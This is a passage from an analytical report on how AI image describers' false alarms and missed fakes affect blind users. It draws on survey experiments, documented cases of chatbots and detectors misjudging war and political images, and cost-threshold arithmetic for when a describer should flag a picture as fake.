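More reassuringly, the accusations didn't change what people thought of the climate policies in the video, and people found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder claim of misinformation. Hameleers and Marquart had predicted the difference in credibility, partly because convincing fake videos were still rare and took a lot of work to make. Neither is true any longer, so an accusation of AI fakery may sound more plausible today.

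The lack of an effect on policy views shows that doubt about a piece of footage doesn't automatically change related opinions. It is weak evidence, though, that people would still believe an attack happened after a real photograph of it was wrongly labelled fake. People can support a climate policy for many reasons unrelated to one politician's video, but whether soldiers shelled a particular building is a question of fact, and a photograph may be a large part of a reader's evidence for it.

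### Whether doubt spreads to other news

A false alarm could also make people doubt unflagged stories. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, studied general warnings in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, with about 2,000 people in each place. Participants saw two Facebook posts containing fact checks, tips for judging news or reports about the spread of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

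In the United States, four of the six types of post made people more sceptical of the true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points, and in Poland four of the six did so by 0.13 to 0.16 points. None had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. Most of the posts also lowered belief in false claims in the United States, by up to 0.37 points. Hoes and colleagues worry about the trade-off between reducing belief in false claims and increasing doubt about true ones, because most people come across far more true news than false news.

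These effects were small, and when the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the extra scepticism and the benefits had disappeared. Scepticism caused by a single warning may fade quickly, but the experiment doesn't show what happens to someone who hears doubts about pictures every day.

Labels on individual items don't seem to spread doubt in the same way. Altay and Gilardi found no clear effect of AI labels on trust in the unlabelled headlines around them or in the news in general. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels on some posts even made people more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made images. Participants may have taken the missing label as a sign that the platform had checked the post and found nothing wrong. A false alarm on one photograph is therefore likely to reduce trust mainly in that photograph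 and the story it illustrates.

### What might change when the verdict is spoken

No one appears to have measured how blind people's belief in a news story changes when an AI describer wrongly calls its photograph fake. The effect could be larger or smaller than in these experiments, and the reasons for expecting either are inferences.

The effect could be larger for blind users because they can't check the label against their own impression of the picture. A sighted participant who saw the label on the Valencia photograph could also see the cars and the street, and might have decided that they looked real. A blind user gets both the description and the label from the same describer. Even a vivid description isn't evidence against the label, because a fake picture could contain the same details.

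The label in the experiment was a couple of words in the corner of an image, which a participant could easily overlook. A spoken verdict may also have a stronger effect because it is harder to miss, and because a chatbot may go on to list supposed signs of forgery that the listener cannot check.

A user who asks whether a picture is real may also be more open to the answer. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false was 16.6 points lower when people opened the assessment than when they didn't. Some of this gap may exist because people opened assessments of headlines they already doubted. But blind users who ask a describer about a picture they find suspicious are also checking something they already doubt.

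On the other hand, the effect could be smaller for blind users because many have learned to distrust descriptions and might treat a flag as one more unreliable remark. The photograph may also matter less to them when they read a full article. The simulated posts contained little more than a caption and a picture, whereas an article also includes the reporter's account, quotations and casualty figures. With a screen reader, the picture is only a few more sentences of that article, and readers still have the other evidence if the describer calls the picture fake.

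The first set of reasons seems stronger for belief in the photograph itself. Blind users distrust AI descriptions partly because they have caught mistakes in them, and mistakes are much harder to catch when the picture shows a distant street. For belief in the event, the amount of surrounding text may matter more than whether the reader can see. A false alarm would probably weaken that belief more when the picture appears in a social media feed with a one-line caption than when it appears in a long news report.

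An experiment could test this by giving blind participants the same news stories and descriptions, with a false alarm added for a random half of them. It would need to ask participants separately whether the photograph was genuine and whether the event had happened. It would also need more participants than most studies of blind users have had. With 100 people, the number in the follow-up experiment by MacLeod and colleagues, and one story each, researchers could reliably detect a drop in belief only if it was at least about 28 percentage points. If each person judged ten stories, and the judgments were independent, researchers could detect a drop of about nine points. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as that of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but not one as small as that of an "AI-generated" label on a headline.

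## Could a describer's mistake help people who deny real events?

A false alarm can spread beyond the original conversation if somebody quotes it. During the Iran war in 2026, social media users cited an AI detector's score as proof that Israel's prime minister was dead, although the video they had tested was genuine. In 2025 a Venezuelan minister posted a chatbot's answer to dismiss footage of a deadly American strike. Neither result came from a description app, so the idea that a wrong answer to a blind user's private question could feed public denial remains partly conjecture.

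### The original argument

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019) for the advantage a liar gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The liar doesn't have to make a fake, but the audience has to know how convincing fakes can be. Most of the article concerns fakes that persuade people of things that never happened.

The dividend therefore grows as people learn more about the danger of fakes. Chesney and Citron also expected people to use the possibility of fakes as an excuse to reject evidence they already disliked. By their logic, a describer that often mentions AI generation could make false denials more plausible even if most of its remarks were correct.

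A denial can be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander before the International Criminal Court who is shown a video of an unlawful order and says somebody cloned the voice. This claim can have procedural value even if the judges reject it, presumably because the prosecution still has to spend time answering it.

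### Five experiments with politicians' denials

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether the tactic works by running five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about real offensive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans). Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false.

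The researchers expected such denials to work by appealing to uncertainty about what is true or by rallying supporters. The version of the statement that appealed to uncertainty drew on comments by politicians such as Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, who had dismissed an Amnesty International report with the words "We are living in a fake news era". In the version meant to rally supporters, the politician blamed opponents for the story.

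Two of the experiments compared videos of the remarks with transcripts of the same clips. The table shows how much each denial raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response. Political psychologists tend to call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Denial | Transcript | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty, 2021 | 0.19 | No clear effect |
| Appeal to uncertainty, 2022 | 0.24 | No clear effect |
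| Blaming opponents, 2021 | 0.15 | No clear effect |
| Blaming opponents, 2022 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of the people who read a transcript without a denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one with a denial. Across the experiments, blaming opponents worked best on people from the politician's own party, but both kinds of denial also won some support from independents and the other party.

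The experiments measured belief separately from support. In three of them, the denials had no clear effect on whether people believed the story. In the last one, Schiff and colleagues asked more precisely whether the politician had really said the words. The share who thought so was 44% without a denial, 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. This result is the most relevant to the denial of real events, but it comes from a single experiment about embarrassing remarks, not deaths.

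Denials of video evidence mostly failed. The exception was an experiment in November 2022, in which only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the earlier experiment. But that experiment also took place just after an election and used a different pool of participants, so the researchers couldn't tell why the result had changed. The wording of the denials may explain part of the gap between video and text, because the politicians called the videos deepfakes but didn't accuse anyone of fabricating the transcripts.

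The experiments included no still photographs. For blind readers, the transcripts may be a closer comparison than the videos, since a describer turns a photograph into text. If denials were less effective against video because people could see and hear the event for themselves, a description would offer much less protection.

### What changes when a machine makes the claim

The politicians in these experiments had an obvious reason to lie, but a describer gains nothing by denying that soldiers shelled a building, so a listener has one less reason to doubt its description. In *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), Sam Gregory, head of the human rights group WITNESS, says that people turn to AI tools because the tools seem neutral to them, and that machine verification "feels more objective than human judgment".

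Gregory works with contested footage, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines by about 13 percentage points. In a separate study, politicians' denials lowered belief by eight or nine points. The studies used different stories and questions, so the gap doesn't show that people trust machines more than politicians.

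A machine's result is also easy to quote. A detector's percentage looks like a lab measurement, and a screenshot of it usually leaves out how often the tool is wrong, which copy of the file it checked and whether it gave a different answer an hour later.

A person who denies an event can also invite followers to check a photograph for themselves with AI apps. Because several apps can run on the same model, followers may get the same wrong answer from seemingly independent sources. This is an inference from how companies build these products, and the public cases do not demonstrate it. Models from different companies can also make different mistakes about the same picture. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok misidentified the photograph of the children's graves in Minab as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia.

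Sharing a model also has an advantage, because its maker may be able to correct an error in many products at once. A correction won't remove screenshots of the error that are already in circulation.

### The prime minister in the café

Rumours that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead began before he posted the café video. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traces them to 9 March 2026, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed his brother. After Netanyahu gave a press briefing on 12 March, users shared a frame in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers. They concluded that AI had generated the footage and that he must be dead. The extra finger was the bulge of his palm, as fact-checkers soon explained, but Grok told users it was "a classic AI artifact".

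On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café near Jerusalem, in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Users objected that his coffee didn't spill and that his pocket seemed to jump. Grok called this video a deepfake too. IBTimes UK's *Is Benjamin Netanyahu Still Alive?* reports that one of Grok's answers was "100% deepfake" and that screenshots spread quickly.

Other users posted the clip with a result from the detector Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. According to Blachez and colleagues, anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts claimed this proved that Netanyahu was dead. Even a correct detection could not have proved that, because a living politician can also appear in an AI-edited video.

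Much of the evidence that the video was real came from outside the video file. The café confirmed the visit to Reuters with photographs and surveillance footage, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026). Tuquero matched beams and shelves in the video to footage of the café from September 2025. Three independent teams analysed the clip for WITNESS, and none found significant evidence of AI manipulation. They thought the blurred background probably came from a phone's portrait mode. The detection company GetReal Security also found no sign of AI, but two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

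A describer could pass on Hive's false alarm without making a mistake itself, by reading a screenshot of the detector's 96.9% score to a blind user.

It is hard to say how much the AI verdicts added to the rumour. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That count starts six days before the café video and presumably includes posts that mocked or corrected the claim. One post with 8.3 million views cited an interrupted television interview with the US treasury secretary as evidence.

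Chowdhury describes a feedback loop in which people doubt a video, an AI tool appears to confirm the doubt, and people use its answer to argue that the video is fake. The order of events fits this account, but we can't tell from that order how many people would have abandoned the rumour if Grok and Hive had judged the video correctly.

### Hungry children in Gaza and a boat in the Caribbean

In the summer of 2025, AI errors had helped people on the other side of the argument over Israel. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that after Grok wrongly said Omar al-Qattaa's photograph of Mariam Dawwas was taken in Yemen, critics accused Aymeric Caron, a pro-Palestinian member of the French parliament, of spreading disinformation by posting it.

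Grok's mistake about the girl in the Gaza City crowd also spread. The EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes "a flood of users echoing Grok's assessment", and Dirga found the claim on Facebook as well as X. In one reply, Grok also said the account that posted the photograph was spreading misinformation. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that people made false claims about other Gaza photographs, posted by the US senator Bernie Sanders, after Grok said they came from Yemen in 2016. Pro-Israel accounts campaigned by claiming the same false origin for pictures of a two-year-old boy.

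Where these children lived was politically important. That July, Netanyahu said there was no starvation in Gaza, while the World Health Organization reported 63 deaths from malnutrition that month. There is no sign that his government relied on Grok, but people who wanted to defend his statement could quote a chatbot that seemed neutral.

In September 2025 Donald Trump announced that US forces had killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean and posted a video of the strike. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied that it was "thus proven" that the video was AI-made, and as proof he shared what appeared to be Gemini's answer. Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump’s Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* reports that the answer called AI generation only "highly likely", on the grounds that the explosion looked like a cartoon and the water looked unnatural.

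Reuters's initial checks with a manipulation detector found no evidence of tampering, according to its report on the site of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Grok gave one user almost the same reasons as Gemini for suspecting AI. Grok's reply also mentioned the Venezuelan claim, so it may have been repeating the minister's post rather than reaching the same view independently.

Venezuela's claim that the video was fake soon became awkward. In Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*, the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, accuses the United States of murdering the people on the boat. The video his colleague had dismissed would have been useful evidence for that accusation.

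### From one user's false alarm to public denial

A blind user's false alarm would have to pass through several steps to affect public belief, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | How well documented |
|---|---|
| A describer calls a genuine photograph fake | Documented for general chatbots, conjecture for dedicated apps |
| The user stops believing the photograph or the story | Measured for wrong verdicts on headlines in the general public, conjecture for blind users |
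| The user decides not to share the photograph | Indirect evidence from wrong AI labels on headlines |
| The user shares the verdict | Documented for Grok's answers, but not known for blind users |
| Someone who denies the event quotes the verdict | Documented for Gemini and Hive |
| More people disbelieve the event as a result | Conjecture |

The documented cases do not include the private steps. Grok's replies were public from the start, and many of the people who quoted Hive or Gemini probably already wanted the footage to be fake when they asked.

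Chesney and Citron explain how a claim can gain credibility as it spreads through an information cascade, in which people stop relying on their own information and pass on what they assume others have checked. An AI's verdict that a photograph is fake could easily spread this way, because everyone who repeats it can assume that a machine has checked the photograph.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI verdict started a false claim. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, reports that on 4 March 2026 a commentator on X said a photograph of the Minab burial site was taken in Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Grok made the same mistake. The commentator may have relied on Grok, Grok may have picked up the claim from posts like this one, or both may have drawn on another source.

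Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2,000 blind users each ask an app about the same genuine photograph. If the app wrongly calls it fake 5% of the time, 100 users will hear a false alarm. If one in 50 of those users shares the false alarm publicly, there will be two posts.

Someone who wants to deny the event can ask a chatbot about the photograph repeatedly and publish only the answer they like, without waiting for either post. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 14 attempts would give them about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. They could also choose a detector that made many mistakes in testing, such as ScamAI in NewsGuard's test. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that people increasingly start with a conclusion and look for evidence that fits it.

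Public denial may therefore depend less on a tool's average error rate than on whether anyone can get a single wrong answer out of it. Posts by blind users would add few such answers. The other 98 people in the example would post nothing about the false alarm, but some of them might have shared the photograph if the app had described it correctly. Fact-checkers' reports can't show how often this happens, because it leaves no public trace.

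### Reasons to expect a small effect

People can deny real events without AI tools. New Lines Magazine reports that after the school strike in Minab, some supporters of Iran's former monarchy blamed a failed Iranian rocket and shared a picture that supposedly showed its launch. The picture showed snowcapped mountains and came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how users accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man raising money in Gaza, of being AI-generated because his blanket had garbled English on it. Such lettering is common on mass-produced textiles, but an AI describer might make the same mistake.

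Distrust of the people who publish a video can lead others to call it fake. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering at an aid site of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an organisation backed by Israel and the United States. Social media users called the footage AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot consider the video propaganda but accept that the footage was real. They argue that all sides now use accusations of fakery when it suits them.

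A claim of fakery may not work much better than an ordinary denial. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared an appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a simple denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It produced only 0.06 more than the simple denial, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Politicians may have gained almost as much from denying scandals before deepfakes existed. Alternatively, growing distrust may have made simple denials more effective too, but the experiment couldn't test this.

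Video evidence was also resistant to the politicians' claims, which is encouraging, though the experiments ended in November 2022, before convincing AI video became widely available. The claims didn't reduce general trust in the media either, compared with no response. The reaction to the café video shows that some people will reject even repeated video proof, but the posts can't show whether they were a large share of the public.

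Fact checks can cancel the benefit of a denial, at least in an experiment. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* describes a test in which some participants read a politician's denial of having made certain remarks, then a statement from a non-partisan fact-checker who had found evidence that the politician made them. The denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, a borderline result. With the fact check, support was about the same as if the politician had said nothing.

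That result depends on people seeing the correction soon after the denial. Participants in the experiment read both within minutes, but in a war a fact check may take days. Alimardani and Rigot argue that lies about war need only create "an interval of doubt", because the initial disbelief has already spread by the time the correction arrives.

A private false alarm is harder to correct than a public one. Fact-checkers could answer the posts about Netanyahu because the posts were public. If a describer wrongly labels a photograph of a bombed school as fake for one blind user, no fact-checker will know about the mistake. The user might still come across an article confirming that the photograph is genuine, but only if other people have publicly doubted it or the user searches for one.

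## Is a false alarm worse than a missed fake?

A false alarm is probably the worse error for most photographs from established news publishers. Few of these photographs are fake, and a reader who wrongly rejects one may never hear that it was real. A missed fake is usually worse when the picture comes with a request for money or could provoke violence.

No one appears to have measured how much either error harms blind users, so the comparison relies on public cases and some arithmetic. The cases involve general chatbots, detectors and Google's image search, not dedicated description apps.

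### Who pays for each error

| Who bears the cost | False alarm | Missed fake | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Rejects a true report | Believes an invented scene and may act on it | A correction can change a belief, but money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back |
| People pictured | Strangers deny what happened to them | Real people appear in scenes that never took place | Only partly, because copies keep circulating |
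| The photographer | Faces an accusation of forgery | May lose sales if an agency withdraws genuine pictures along with fakes | Original files can help, if the accusers accept them |
| The public | Loses evidence of a real event | Gains false evidence, and may distrust genuine pictures once someone exposes the fake | Slowly, and corrections reach fewer people |

In March 2026, the photographer Erfan Kouchari had to defend himself after an X user called his pictures "very likely all AI-generated". He had photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran for a state-affiliated Iranian agency. The user cited output from Gemini and ChatGPT, along with coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly showed traces of AI. One specialist who examined the heatmaps believed that they were themselves AI-generated.

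Kouchari posted his original pictures next to the edited versions, though he wrote that even the raw files wouldn't convince his accusers. The post got 615 likes before he deleted it, according to *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026). A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, so independent evidence was available throughout the dispute.

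False alarms also create work for people who document disasters and abuses. In a blog post about the Red Cross's *World Disasters Report 2026*, WITNESS (2026) describes how humanitarian organisations have to prove that an event happened when people deny it.

The harm from missed fakes varies more. After the stabbing attack on a train at Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, an AI-generated picture of an injured man lying in a carriage spread online. Grok replied to a user that the picture "appears to be a genuine photo". The AI summary in Google Lens, an image-search tool, called it a still from a BBC report, and on other searches attributed it to a television drama or a police training exercise. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025) reports that Grok's replies supported its original answer when someone pointed out that ChatGPT had given a different one, but that it later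 answered one user that the picture was AI-generated.

The attack was real, so a blind user who trusted Grok would have been wrong about one man in one carriage but right that people had been stabbed on a train. A false alarm about a genuine picture of the scene might have made the same user doubt that the attack had happened. But news outlets covered the attack so widely that neither mistake was likely to last.

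### Fakes that reached the newsrooms

Fake pictures from Iran did more damage, because they came through channels that readers and editors trust. An Iranian agency, SalamPix, supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to other agencies' databases. From there they reached the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the German outlets *Der Spiegel* and DW. One picture showed the supposed aftermath of a missile strike in Tehran, with lettering that belonged to no language. Another supposedly showed a gunman firing on protesters in January 2026, but his shoes didn't match.

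Baig and Kietzmann (2026) explain in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* that DW receives an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day, so its editors can't examine each one. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures would give them about 1,400 false alarms a day.

The newsrooms corrected the mistake. According to the photo-industry site Kaptur, the Dutch agency ANP checked the pictures after a tip from the Belgian agency Belga, and blocked about 1,000 of them. DW removed every SalamPix picture and added a correction to each article it changed. A screen reader can read the correction aloud, but someone who had already finished the article would have to come back to hear it.

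This makes the fakes easier to correct than a private false alarm, which no editor knows about. But a fake on social media may never be corrected, and more media outlets are publishing AI-generated content by accident. In a 2026 survey cited by Kaptur, 23.6% of outlets said they had done so, up from 18.6% a year earlier.

A missed fake can later lead to something like false alarms, because newsrooms that discover it may remove genuine pictures too. A forensics company examined five suspect SalamPix pictures for *Der Spiegel* and found signs of AI in four but not in the fifth, a picture of Iranian schoolgirls, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI*. That doesn't prove the fifth picture is genuine, but agencies that blocked everything from SalamPix probably removed some real photographs. These removals made sense once the supplier had lost its credibility.

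The forged picture of the gunman could do lasting harm for the same reason. Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January, as anlen and Alimardani note. Someone who wants to deny those killings can now point to a forgery that reputable outlets published.

### What a correct flag is worth

In July 2026 a picture spread on X and Reddit that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. McConnell had been in hospital since June, and people were already speculating about his health. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Payne got the same result from OpenAI's checking tool, and searched for news reports of the scene but found none (*FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, 2026).

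That flag was valuable because it came with evidence that didn't depend on eyesight. A blind user could repeat the news search and, if the website worked with a screen reader, the watermark check. They couldn't check the tangled tubes, waxy skin and warped background that Payne also listed.

A describer would still have needed the right checker. In eWeek's small test, Gemini failed to detect an image made by ChatGPT, and OpenAI's tool failed to recognise a screenshot of one of its own images. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark in the McConnell picture had survived screenshots, so the test doesn't show that screenshots always remove watermarks. But a blind user who asked Gemini about the picture that week could easily have heard that it contained no watermark.

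The opposite error occurred days later, after McConnell's office released a photograph on 12 July of him with his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Social media users called it AI-generated, and Grok described it as "the exact same one" from his recovery in April 2023. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* found no copy from before 12 July, and two forensics experts found no sign of AI. The newspaper in McConnell's hand matched that day's *Washington Post* sports page.

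In this case the two errors led to much the same false belief. Someone who missed the fake would have believed that McConnell was close to death, and someone who accepted Grok's misattribution might have concluded that his office was hiding his condition.

Even a correct flag doesn't always undo a fake's influence. During the Hungarian election campaign, the ruling party Fidesz posted a video of a girl mourning a father killed in war, with a caption admitting that it might be AI-made. In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board, WITNESS (2026) argues that content with such a disclosure can still shape people's views. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) cites similar findings on AI-written text and manipulated photographs. In the labelling experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, correct labels made people only slightly more likely to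 reject false claims.

### How sure a describer should be

The harm from each kind of error determines how likely a fake must be before flagging a picture is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a picture is fake, given all the information available to the describer. Let C_false be the harm from a false alarm and C_miss the harm from a missed fake.

If the describer flags the picture, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it says nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which happens when

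p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan with a rule for how sure a classifier should be before it raises an alarm. If a false alarm and a missed fake are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is three times as harmful, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, so a describer that is 70% sure a picture is fake should not call it fake.

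The factor of three is only an illustration, but researchers could estimate the real one by asking people how likely a fake must be before they would want a warning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses this approach in medicine. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a blind reader who wanted to hear "fake" only if the estimated probability of a fake were at least 75% would be treating a false alarm as three times as bad as a missed fake. The threshold would probably differ between a war photograph and an appeal for money.

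The rule assumes that a correct flag removes all the harm of a fake. If it removes only half, C_miss counts for half as much, and the 75% threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 0.5), or about 86%.

### The same detector with few fakes and with many

A describer can't apply the threshold directly to a detector's verdict, because the chance that the verdict is right also depends on what share of the pictures people ask about are fake (the base rate).

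In NewsGuard's test, for example, the detector ZeroGPT wrongly flagged three of 15 genuine photographs (20%) and caught 14 of 15 heavily edited ones (about 93%). At those rates, if it checked 1,000 pictures and 5% were fake, it would flag about 190 of the 950 genuine pictures and 47 of the 50 fakes, so only about one flag in five would be correct. The table shows how that share changes with the base rate of fakes.

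| Share of fakes | Genuine pictures flagged | Fakes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 9 | 5% |
| 5% | 190 | 47 | 20% |
| 39% | 122 | 364 | 75% |
| 50% | 100 | 467 | 82% |

If a false alarm does three times as much harm as a missed fake, a flag is worth passing on only when the flagged image is at least 75% likely to be fake. A ZeroGPT flag reaches that threshold when about 39% of images are fake. Below that share, a describer that passed on every flag would do more harm than one that never mentioned authenticity.

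The false-alarm rate and the share of fakes caught each come from only 15 images, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from about 4% to 48% for false alarms and from about 68% to nearly 100% for caught fakes. If the base rate is 5%, then 55% of flags would be right at the best ends of both intervals, but only 7% at the worst ends. The base rate needed to reach the 75% threshold could be anywhere from about 12% to 68%. NewsGuard's fakes were edited photographs, and the detector might do better or worse on pictures that AI generated from scratch.

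A much better detector has the same problem when fakes are rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of one that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine images. If 1% of images are fake, about 52% of its flags are wrong. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of several detectors raised 9.4 times as many false alarms as the single detector AIDE-ProGAN. With 1% fakes, nearly 90% of the combination's flags would be wrong, compared with about 43% of AIDE-ProGAN's.

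Tests that contain mostly fakes can hide this weakness. Of the 100 images in *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79 were fake. Z.ai's general model GLM-5.2 called all 21 real images fake and was still 71% accurate. A program that answered "fake" every time would have been 79% accurate.

A positive watermark result is much stronger evidence. Suppose a checker finds a watermark in half of all fakes and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 genuine photographs. If 1% of images are fake, about 98% of its positive results would be right. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the real rate for Google's checker may be higher, since in Full Fact's investigation it flagged five politicians' pictures that appeared to be real.

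No one knows what share of the pictures blind users ask about are fake. About a third of the cases that reach WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force are genuine recordings or images that someone has called AI-generated. At most about two-thirds are therefore fake, and at that share 90% of ZeroGPT's flags would be right. But people send the group material that is already in dispute, including audio and video. A blind reader who asks for descriptions of ordinary newspaper photographs probably encounters far fewer fakes.

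A describer needs stronger evidence to comment on authenticity without being asked than to answer a question about a suspicious picture, because the user's question is a sign that something may be wrong. The source matters too, but an app that receives only the picture may not know whether it came from Reuters or an anonymous account.

### When a missed fake is worse

The balance can shift toward calling an image fake if missed fakes become more harmful, which lowers the threshold in the formula, or if fakes become more common, which means weaker evidence is enough to reach that threshold.

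Scams mainly change how much harm each error does. In News Media Coalition's *Deepfakes at industrial scale*, the British minister Jess Phillips gives the example of a grandmother deceived by a fake video of her grandchild. If a blind grandmother gets a picture of her grandchild in a hospital bed, with a request for money, a false alarm might lead her to phone the family unnecessarily, but she could lose her savings if the describer misses a fake. If a missed fake is four times as bad as a false alarm, the describer should warn her once the probability of a fake passes 20%. The false alarm would be more serious if she couldn't reach the family and the child really needed help.

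A picture is more likely to be fake if it comes from a feed full of generated ones. Lead Stories' *Don't Let Fake Father-Daughter Hospital Scenes Put Your Judgment In A Coma* (2026) describes a series of videos, many of them AI-made, in which a father weeps beside his unconscious daughter and asks viewers to pray. If 80% of such clips were fake, for example, a warning would be justified before running any detector, even if the describer required a 75% probability of fakery to give one.

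The describer would still have to avoid applying that suspicion to everything in the feed. A genuine photograph from a hospital in a war zone may resemble these clips, and a describer that judged only by the type of scene would flag it too.

Fakes that could provoke violence are harder to weigh, because most of the harm falls on other people. After a stabbing in Birmingham, England, people shared a picture of masked men carrying axes, supposedly at a hospital in the city. Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* reports that somebody had made or edited it with Google's AI tools and that the police said there had been no disorder at the city's hospitals. A describer that passed this picture as genuine could frighten patients away or encourage someone to retaliate.

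In an emergency, a false alarm can be as dangerous as a missed fake, because either error can lead to deaths. If a describer wrongly called a photograph of a fire near a blind user's home fake, the user might not leave. The user needs to know where to find the latest police or fire service advice more than they need a guess about whether the photograph is real.

### Users who cannot look again

Both errors harm blind users more than sighted ones because blind users can't check the picture by eye. This matters especially for missed fakes, since a description can leave out the signs of forgery. The Huntingdon picture had garbled text on the backs of the police officers and paramedics, and the seats didn't match those on the real train. A description of "police officers and paramedics helping an injured man on a train" would be accurate, but a blind listener would hear nothing odd in it. A listener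 who knew the trains on that line might have noticed the mismatch if the description had included the seats.

Sighted people make both errors too. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judged real and generated images from ten categories of legal evidence. They wrongly rejected more than 27.5% of the real images in every category. They called 51.3% of real receipts fake and missed 29.1% of generated ones, the lowest miss rate of any category. Across the categories, people tended to miss fewer fakes where they rejected more real images (a correlation of −0.60). Greater suspicion may therefore lead people, as well as machines, to miss fewer fakes but reject more real images.

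How certain a describer should be before it flags a picture as fake depends on how harmful a false alarm is relative to a missed fake. If being unable to check the picture doubles the harm of both mistakes, the threshold stays at 75%, and a describer for blind users needs no more certainty than one for sighted users. The sensible response to the greater harm would be to improve the describer's evidence, for instance by connecting it to a better image search.

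An image describer should require stronger evidence before calling an image fake for blind users only if blindness increases the harm from false alarms more than the harm from missed fakes. For news pictures it probably does, because fact-checkers are more likely to correct a popular fake than a false alarm given to one user. For scams the opposite may be true, because a missed fake can lead to a loss before anyone publishes a warning.

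### A third option

Besides calling a picture fake or saying nothing, the describer could report the evidence it has, such as a watermark result or the name of an agency that published the picture, without giving a verdict.

This option also burdens the user, who spends time on the evidence and may remain uncertain. Call that burden C_report, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for genuine and fake pictures. A verdict of "fake" is better than a report only if (1 − p) × C_false is less than C_report. Silence is better than a report only if p × C_miss is less than C_report.

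Suppose a missed fake does 1 unit of harm, a false alarm 3, and reporting the evidence without a verdict 0.3. The describer should say "fake" only if the probability is above 90%, say nothing if it is below 30%, and report the evidence in between. If half the images are fake, a ZeroGPT flag is right 82% of the time. That would justify a verdict if the only alternative were silence, but a describer that can report the evidence should do that instead.

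Statisticians call letting a system decline to decide "classification with a reject option". Chow published the basic rule for equally serious errors in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. If declining to decide is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the system only has to determine whether the probability that a photo is fake is above 80%, below 20% or in between.

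The next table compares three policies for 1,000 pictures, using ZeroGPT's rates and the same invented costs.

| What the describer does | Total cost with 5% fakes | Total cost with 50% fakes |
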